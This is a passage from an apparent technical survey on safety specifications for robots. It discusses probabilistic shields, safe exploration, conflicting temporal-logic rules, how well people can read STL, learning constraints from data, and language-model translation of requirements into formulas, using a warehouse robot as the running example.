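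For example, suppose the robot in the small game is at speed 1 and considers gaps of 3 and 4 equally likely. The camera reports 4. It does so in 85 to 95% of cases when the gap is 4, and in 5 to 15% of cases when the gap is 3. The probability that the gap really is 4 is then at least

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15) = 85%

and at most 95%. If the designer requires 90%, the shield blocks acceleration. With the single best estimates of 90% and 10%, the result would be exactly 90%, and the shield would allow it.

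An older kind of shield considers which states are possible but not how probable they are. It is also safe, but it permits hardly any actions when the camera can occasionally confuse any two positions. The new shield avoids this problem but needs much more computation. In tests on four tasks, the version with a guarantee worked for the smaller models but not for the largest. A version that samples beliefs needs less computation and could handle larger models, but it has no guarantee. Both versions assume that the model of motion is exactly right, so they could still fail on a wet floor that the model doesn't account for.

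### Exploring an unknown floor

Sometimes the robot knows its own position but not where the hazards are. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot explore outwards from a region known to be safe, on the assumption that danger changes gradually from place to place. Suppose a spot on the warehouse floor has a slipperiness of 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and slipperiness changes by at most 0.1 per metre. Every spot within 3 m is then acceptable.

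The robot cannot simply drive to all of them, because it could skid on the way. In the basic version of the method, a new state has to pass three tests. The state itself must be acceptable, the robot must be able to return from it to the safe region, and the robot must be able to reach it without risking a skid into a state that fails the first two tests. The robot chooses the most informative measurements using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for each place.

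Shinde and colleagues extend this to pushing objects of unknown weight or friction and demonstrate the method on a real robot arm. The method still requires observations of the robot's full state and advance knowledge of how likely each skid is.

### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy that learned its safety margin from a reward has no separate setting that the designer can adjust when conditions change. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm learned to keep a buffer from an obstacle. When the obstacle's radius grew from 5 to 5.5 cm, the collision rate rose from 0.9% to 5.3%, because the buffer stayed the same. A stronger reward for keeping away increased the clearance, but at the strongest setting, the arm never learned to reach the goal in three of ten training runs. The paper makes no claim about real arms,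 which would add sensor noise and more complicated motion.

When run without a shield, the indoor robot with the small, verifiable safety module violated its safety properties in at most 2.7% of simulated runs but collided in five of 18 real ones. The two figures count slightly different events, and 18 runs is a small sample. But if the real collision rate were 2.7%, only about one in 10,000 sets of 18 runs would have five or more collisions.

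## Does the formula say what its authors meant?

Shields, proofs and tests all take a finished formula as given. Even with perfect sensors and a perfect model of motion, the warehouse robot may satisfy G(d ≥ 0.5) on every trip and still not do what the manager wanted.

### Obeying the rule and missing its purpose

A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies both warehouse rules. A reward for deliveries gets it moving, but can also lead it to operate at the limits of the rules. The shortest way around the pillar follows the half-metre boundary, so a robot rewarded for speed will drive along that boundary every time it passes. The manager probably meant half a metre as a minimum for tight spots, not as the usual distance.

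The weaker rule for moving obstacles, G(v > 0 → d ≥ 0.5), leaves another gap. A robot that stops in a doorway and stays there satisfies it, even if people need that door to escape a fire. The manager could add

G(inDoorway → F[0,5] ¬inDoorway)

so that the robot has to leave any doorway within five seconds. But if people stand close by on both sides of the door, the robot can't leave without moving too close to someone.

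The rule may also omit an object that the robot should avoid. In the distance rule, d is the distance to the pillar. If someone leaves a ladder in the aisle, the robot can drive into it without violating the formula, and a shield built from the formula won't stop it. The manager could redefine d as the distance to the nearest object of any kind. That would cover the ladder if the sensor detects it, but it would also cover the shelf, so the robot couldn't get close enough to collect a box.

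### Rules that conflict

A set of rules can be impossible to obey even when each rule is reasonable. If the only way to the shelf is through a 1.2 m gap between two pillars, and the robot needs 1.6 m to obey the distance rule, then a formula that requires it to obey the rule and reach the shelf is unsatisfiable on this floor.

Speed rules can conflict in the same way. Suppose the manager wants to keep traffic moving in a busy aisle and adds G(inAisle → v ≥ 0.8). Where the aisle overlaps the slow zone, the robot must drive at least 0.8 m/s and at most 0.5 m/s. A program that checks whether the two formulas are satisfiable together will still report that they are, because a robot that stays out of the overlap obeys both.

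Even if the aisle only borders the slow zone, the robot would have to slow from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s at the boundary. It can lose only 0.2 m/s between one decision and the next, so it needs about 0.1 m of floor between the two areas to slow down. Computing a control-invariant set for the combined rules reveals this conflict, which the formulas alone don't show.

Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than contradictory rules because they can make a proof succeed. Suppose we assume that forklifts never drop below 0.5 m/s and that they always stop at the crossing. No run in which a forklift reaches the crossing can satisfy both assumptions, so the claim "if the assumptions hold, the robot keeps its distance" is true in all such runs under any policy, even one that drives the robot into forklifts.

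Traffic rules can themselves conflict. Under the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a vessel may have to hold its course for one ship and turn away for another. Krasowski and Althoff note that two vessels can always comply with the regulations, but three or more sometimes cannot, and that the regulations include no way to resolve the conflict. In earlier work, Krasowski and colleagues concluded that regulators need to resolve it before autonomous vessels can operate commercially.

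### Priorities and minimal violation

A designer can prepare for conflicts between rules by ranking them. Krasowski and Althoff call a ranked set of formulas a rulebook. In their rulebook, the three rules about giving way rank equally, below the emergency rule and above the duty to keep course and speed. That duty ranks lowest because the other ship may turn in a way that obliges the agent's ship to give way.

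If this order were applied to three ships, a vessel that has to hold course for one ship and give way to another would give way. But the crew of the first ship expects it to hold course, and may steer into its new path. If the vessel has to give way to two ships that require opposite turns, the order doesn't help, because both duties have the same rank.

When no action satisfies every rule, a program can look for the one with the least serious violation. Suppose a forklift is closing in from behind, and the robot has two options:

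| Option | Distance to a person | Speed in the slow zone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m, as required | 0.8 m/s for 2 s, which is 0.3 m/s too fast |
| B | 0.4 m, which is 0.1 m too close | 0.5 m/s, as required |

If distance outranks speed, the program compares the distance violations first and chooses A. It compares speed violations only to break a tie. A weighted sum would need an exchange rate between metres and metres per second, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty.

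Under a strict ranking, coming one millimetre too close to a person counts as worse than any speed in the slow zone, so the program could drive through the zone at 2 m/s to avoid coming that close. The designer can reduce the problem by ignoring very small violations, but must then decide what counts as small. The designer must also decide whether to measure violations by size, duration or both.

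### Can people judge what a formula permits?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. The 2019 paper about robots that cook and serve hot dogs has "interpretable" in its title. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on people other than the authors.

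They ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid stationary red agents and bring a flag home. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for blue's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

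- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but lets blue lose.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards calling specifications valid. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. This is worrying for safety because the purpose of checking a rule is to find the harmful behaviour it still allows.

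Scores rose with self-rated familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 participants who called themselves familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Some questions showed the specification in English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats.

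The task was hard because participants had to consider every possible plan. It was also new to all of them, and the group of experts was small. Siu and colleagues therefore don't apply the 45% directly to engineers who check real robots. Accuracy was higher in an earlier study they reanalysed, in which people who knew LTL only had to judge whether one trajectory satisfied a formula. But the warehouse manager has the harder task of judging whether everything the formula permits is acceptable.

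Siu and colleagues suggest showing example trajectories next to the specification. For the warehouse, a program could display a robot that is parked in the doorway but still satisfies the rule. The manager would probably notice that problem sooner in a picture than in the formula.

### Learning thresholds from labelled trips

Some people can recognise unsafe driving but can't say where the limit should be. In that case, a program can estimate the limit if the designer supplies a template such as G(d ≥ c), where c is the unknown limit, and a set of trips labelled safe or unsafe.

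Suppose the robot's closest distances to the pillar were 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 m on three safe trips, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.42 m on three unsafe ones. Any c above 0.42 and up to 0.55 separates the safe trips from the unsafe ones. To narrow the range, the program needs trips that come close to the true limit.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, get such trips from the learning agent itself. They start with ten safe and ten unsafe trajectories and repeat four steps:

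1. A program searches for the thresholds with the lowest error, which is the average of two shares: safe trajectories that violate the formula and unsafe trajectories that satisfy it.
2. The agent trains with this formula as its constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier.
3. The trained agent produces 50 new trajectories, and an expert labels them.
4. If enough of them are safe (75% or 90%, depending on the task), the process ends. Otherwise the new labels join the data.

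They tested this on three simulated tasks and compared it with agents that had no safety rule or knew the true one:

| Task | True limits | Learned limits | Violations per episode, no rule | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Reach goals among eight hazards | 16 coordinates | 16 coordinates | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
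| Run below a speed limit | 3.21 | 3.35 | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The learned speed limit is about 4% too high, yet it classified every labelled trajectory correctly. None of those trajectories can have had a top speed between the learned limit and the true one, so the error could not be detected from the labels. The results were worse in the hazard task, where the program placed one hazard 0.6 units from its true centre, more than the hazard's radius of 0.4. The agent broke the rule about five times as often as the one that had the true positions.

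The method assumes that the template is right. If the template mentions only the pillar, no value of c will protect the ladder. The method also assumes that the labels are correct. In these experiments, a program computed the labels from the true rule, so they contained no human mistakes. For the hazard task, which took 17 rounds on average, an expert would have had to label about 850 trajectories. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge this burden and give no guarantee that the final policy is safe.

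### Learning rules from good driving

Unsafe examples can be hard to get because collecting them can mean causing accidents, such as crashing a forklift. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, use only expert demonstrations. A decision tree finds the ranges in which the experts kept quantities such as speed and distance. Everything outside these ranges counts as a violation, and a program writes the ranges as a formula with "and" and "or".

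Many of these rules are unnecessary, since experts avoid some states only because they have no reason to go there. The program therefore records how often a learning agent breaks each rule and deletes those the agent rarely breaks. It keeps the rest because if an agent gains reward by doing something experts never do, the experts probably had a reason to avoid it.

Baert and colleagues applied the method to recordings of German motorway traffic. The resulting agent collided and left the road less often than one with a hand-designed penalty for both. The learned formula is also readable enough to criticise. It includes a minimum speed of 20.67 m/s (74 km/h) and a minimum gap of 18.83 m to the car ahead, so a car that reaches the back of a traffic jam has to break one of these rules. Under another rule, which Baert and colleagues call debatable, the car should move into the left lane whenever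 certain gaps there are large.

A safety rule learned from demonstrations reflects what the experts meant only if they avoided a state because it was dangerous. They may have avoided it out of habit, or because their task never took them there. In simulated tests, Baert and colleagues learned rules from agents that pushed a box and applied them to an agent that only had to reach a goal. The rules were so strict that its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Rules from the goal task were too loose for box pushing and roughly doubled the safety cost. Many sets of rules fit the same demonstrations, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which set the experts had in mind. The method also covers only rules about single moments, so it can't learn a deadline. Baert and colleagues plan to extend it to temporal logic.

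A program can also work out the intended formula by asking the user questions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes such a method for people who know what they want but can't write temporal logic. The user labels example trajectories and, where possible, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it, so the program can start from millions of candidates, but one wrong label could eliminate the right formula.

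### From plain language to a formula

The manager could also write the rule in English and let a language model translate it into a formula. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common tool for this, ahead of older programs based on grammar rules and fixed patterns.

Reported accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested seven models on 500 expert-written requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89% correctly at the first attempt, and a newer model did no better than its predecessor. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which 73% of the requirements call for a calculation, such as converting "10,000 ft" and "half an hour" into metres and seconds. General-purpose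 models matched the reference formula in only 17 to 31% of the English cases. Exact matching is too strict, because two different formulas can mean the same thing, but even the best systems got only about half right when people judged the meaning of 100 English translations.

Small errors can reverse a rule. These examples apply common types of error to the warehouse:

| Intended formula | Faulty translation | Effect of the error |
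|---|---|---|
| G(d ≥ 0.5) | F(d ≥ 0.5) | The robot may hit the pillar if it is far enough away at some other moment |
| G(inZone → v ≤ 0.5) | G(v ≤ 0.5 → inZone) | The robot may race through the zone but may not drive slowly outside it |
| G(dₚ ≤ 2 → F[0,1](v < 0.3)) | G(dₚ ≤ 2 → F[0,60](v < 0.3)) | The robot has a minute to slow down instead of a second |

Ye and Yin describe a model that wrote "eventually" instead of "always" and another translation that changed 15 minutes to 15 seconds. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models reversed "if … then". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a model translated "unless" in aerospace requirements as a simple "not", when it meant "until a condition occurs".

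A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong things. The rule "stay away from the pillar" is of little use if the program links "pillar" to the wrong object on the map. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) points out that near-perfect scores on older benchmarks hide this problem. In a warehouse test in *GinSign* (2025), two earlier systems got the logical structure right in 99% and 100% of cases. When the formulas also had to refer to the correct objects and actions, the figures fell to 46% and 39%.

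Some checks are automatic. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a small language model to grammatical formulas and shows it relevant examples, which raised one model's share of correct translations from 31.4% to 67.1%. A program can also test whether a formula is satisfiable. But all three faulty formulas in the table are grammatical and satisfiable, so these checks would miss their faults.

To catch such errors, someone has to compare the formula with what the author wanted. Ye and Yin have a program translate each formula back into English and show the result to the user, who accepts it or explains what is wrong. For F(d ≥ 0.5), the manager would read "at some moment, the robot is at least half a metre from the pillar" and could object. With this loop, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2%. Telling a model only that its formula was wrong helped much less.

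An automated judge played the user in that experiment. Experts then reviewed 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong. In 280 sessions with real users, the users accepted a formula from the four strongest models in 92.5 to 100% of cases.

These results seem to conflict with those of Siu and colleagues, whose participants did no better with English text than with formulas, but the two tasks differed. Ye and Yin's users compared one sentence with their own intention, while Siu's participants had to work out everything a specification allowed. A manager may correctly confirm that "the robot always stays at least half a metre from the pillar" is what they meant without thinking of the doorway or the ladder.

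### Correcting a formula

Mistakes in a formula are usually easier to correct than mistakes in a reward. If half a metre turns out to be too close, the manager can change 0.5 to 0.7 and have a program recompute the shield. The robot will then stay at least 0.7 m away, as long as the model is right and the robot starts with enough room. With a reward, the designer has to train the agent again to find out what raising the collision penalty from 200 to 300 points does.

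The manager can also test a formula before any robot uses it. A program can check it against recorded trips, as Maierhofer and colleagues did with their motorway rules, and list every violation. If a trip that everyone considers safe breaks the rule, the rule is probably too strict. If a trip that ended in a near miss satisfies the rule, the rule is missing something. Nobody can check a reward weight against a recording this way, because the weight has no meaning by itself.

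These tests can only reveal problems that occur in the recordings. If nobody has ever left a ladder in the aisle, every recorded trip may agree with the formula, but a proof that the robot satisfies the formula still won't show that the robot is safe around ladders.
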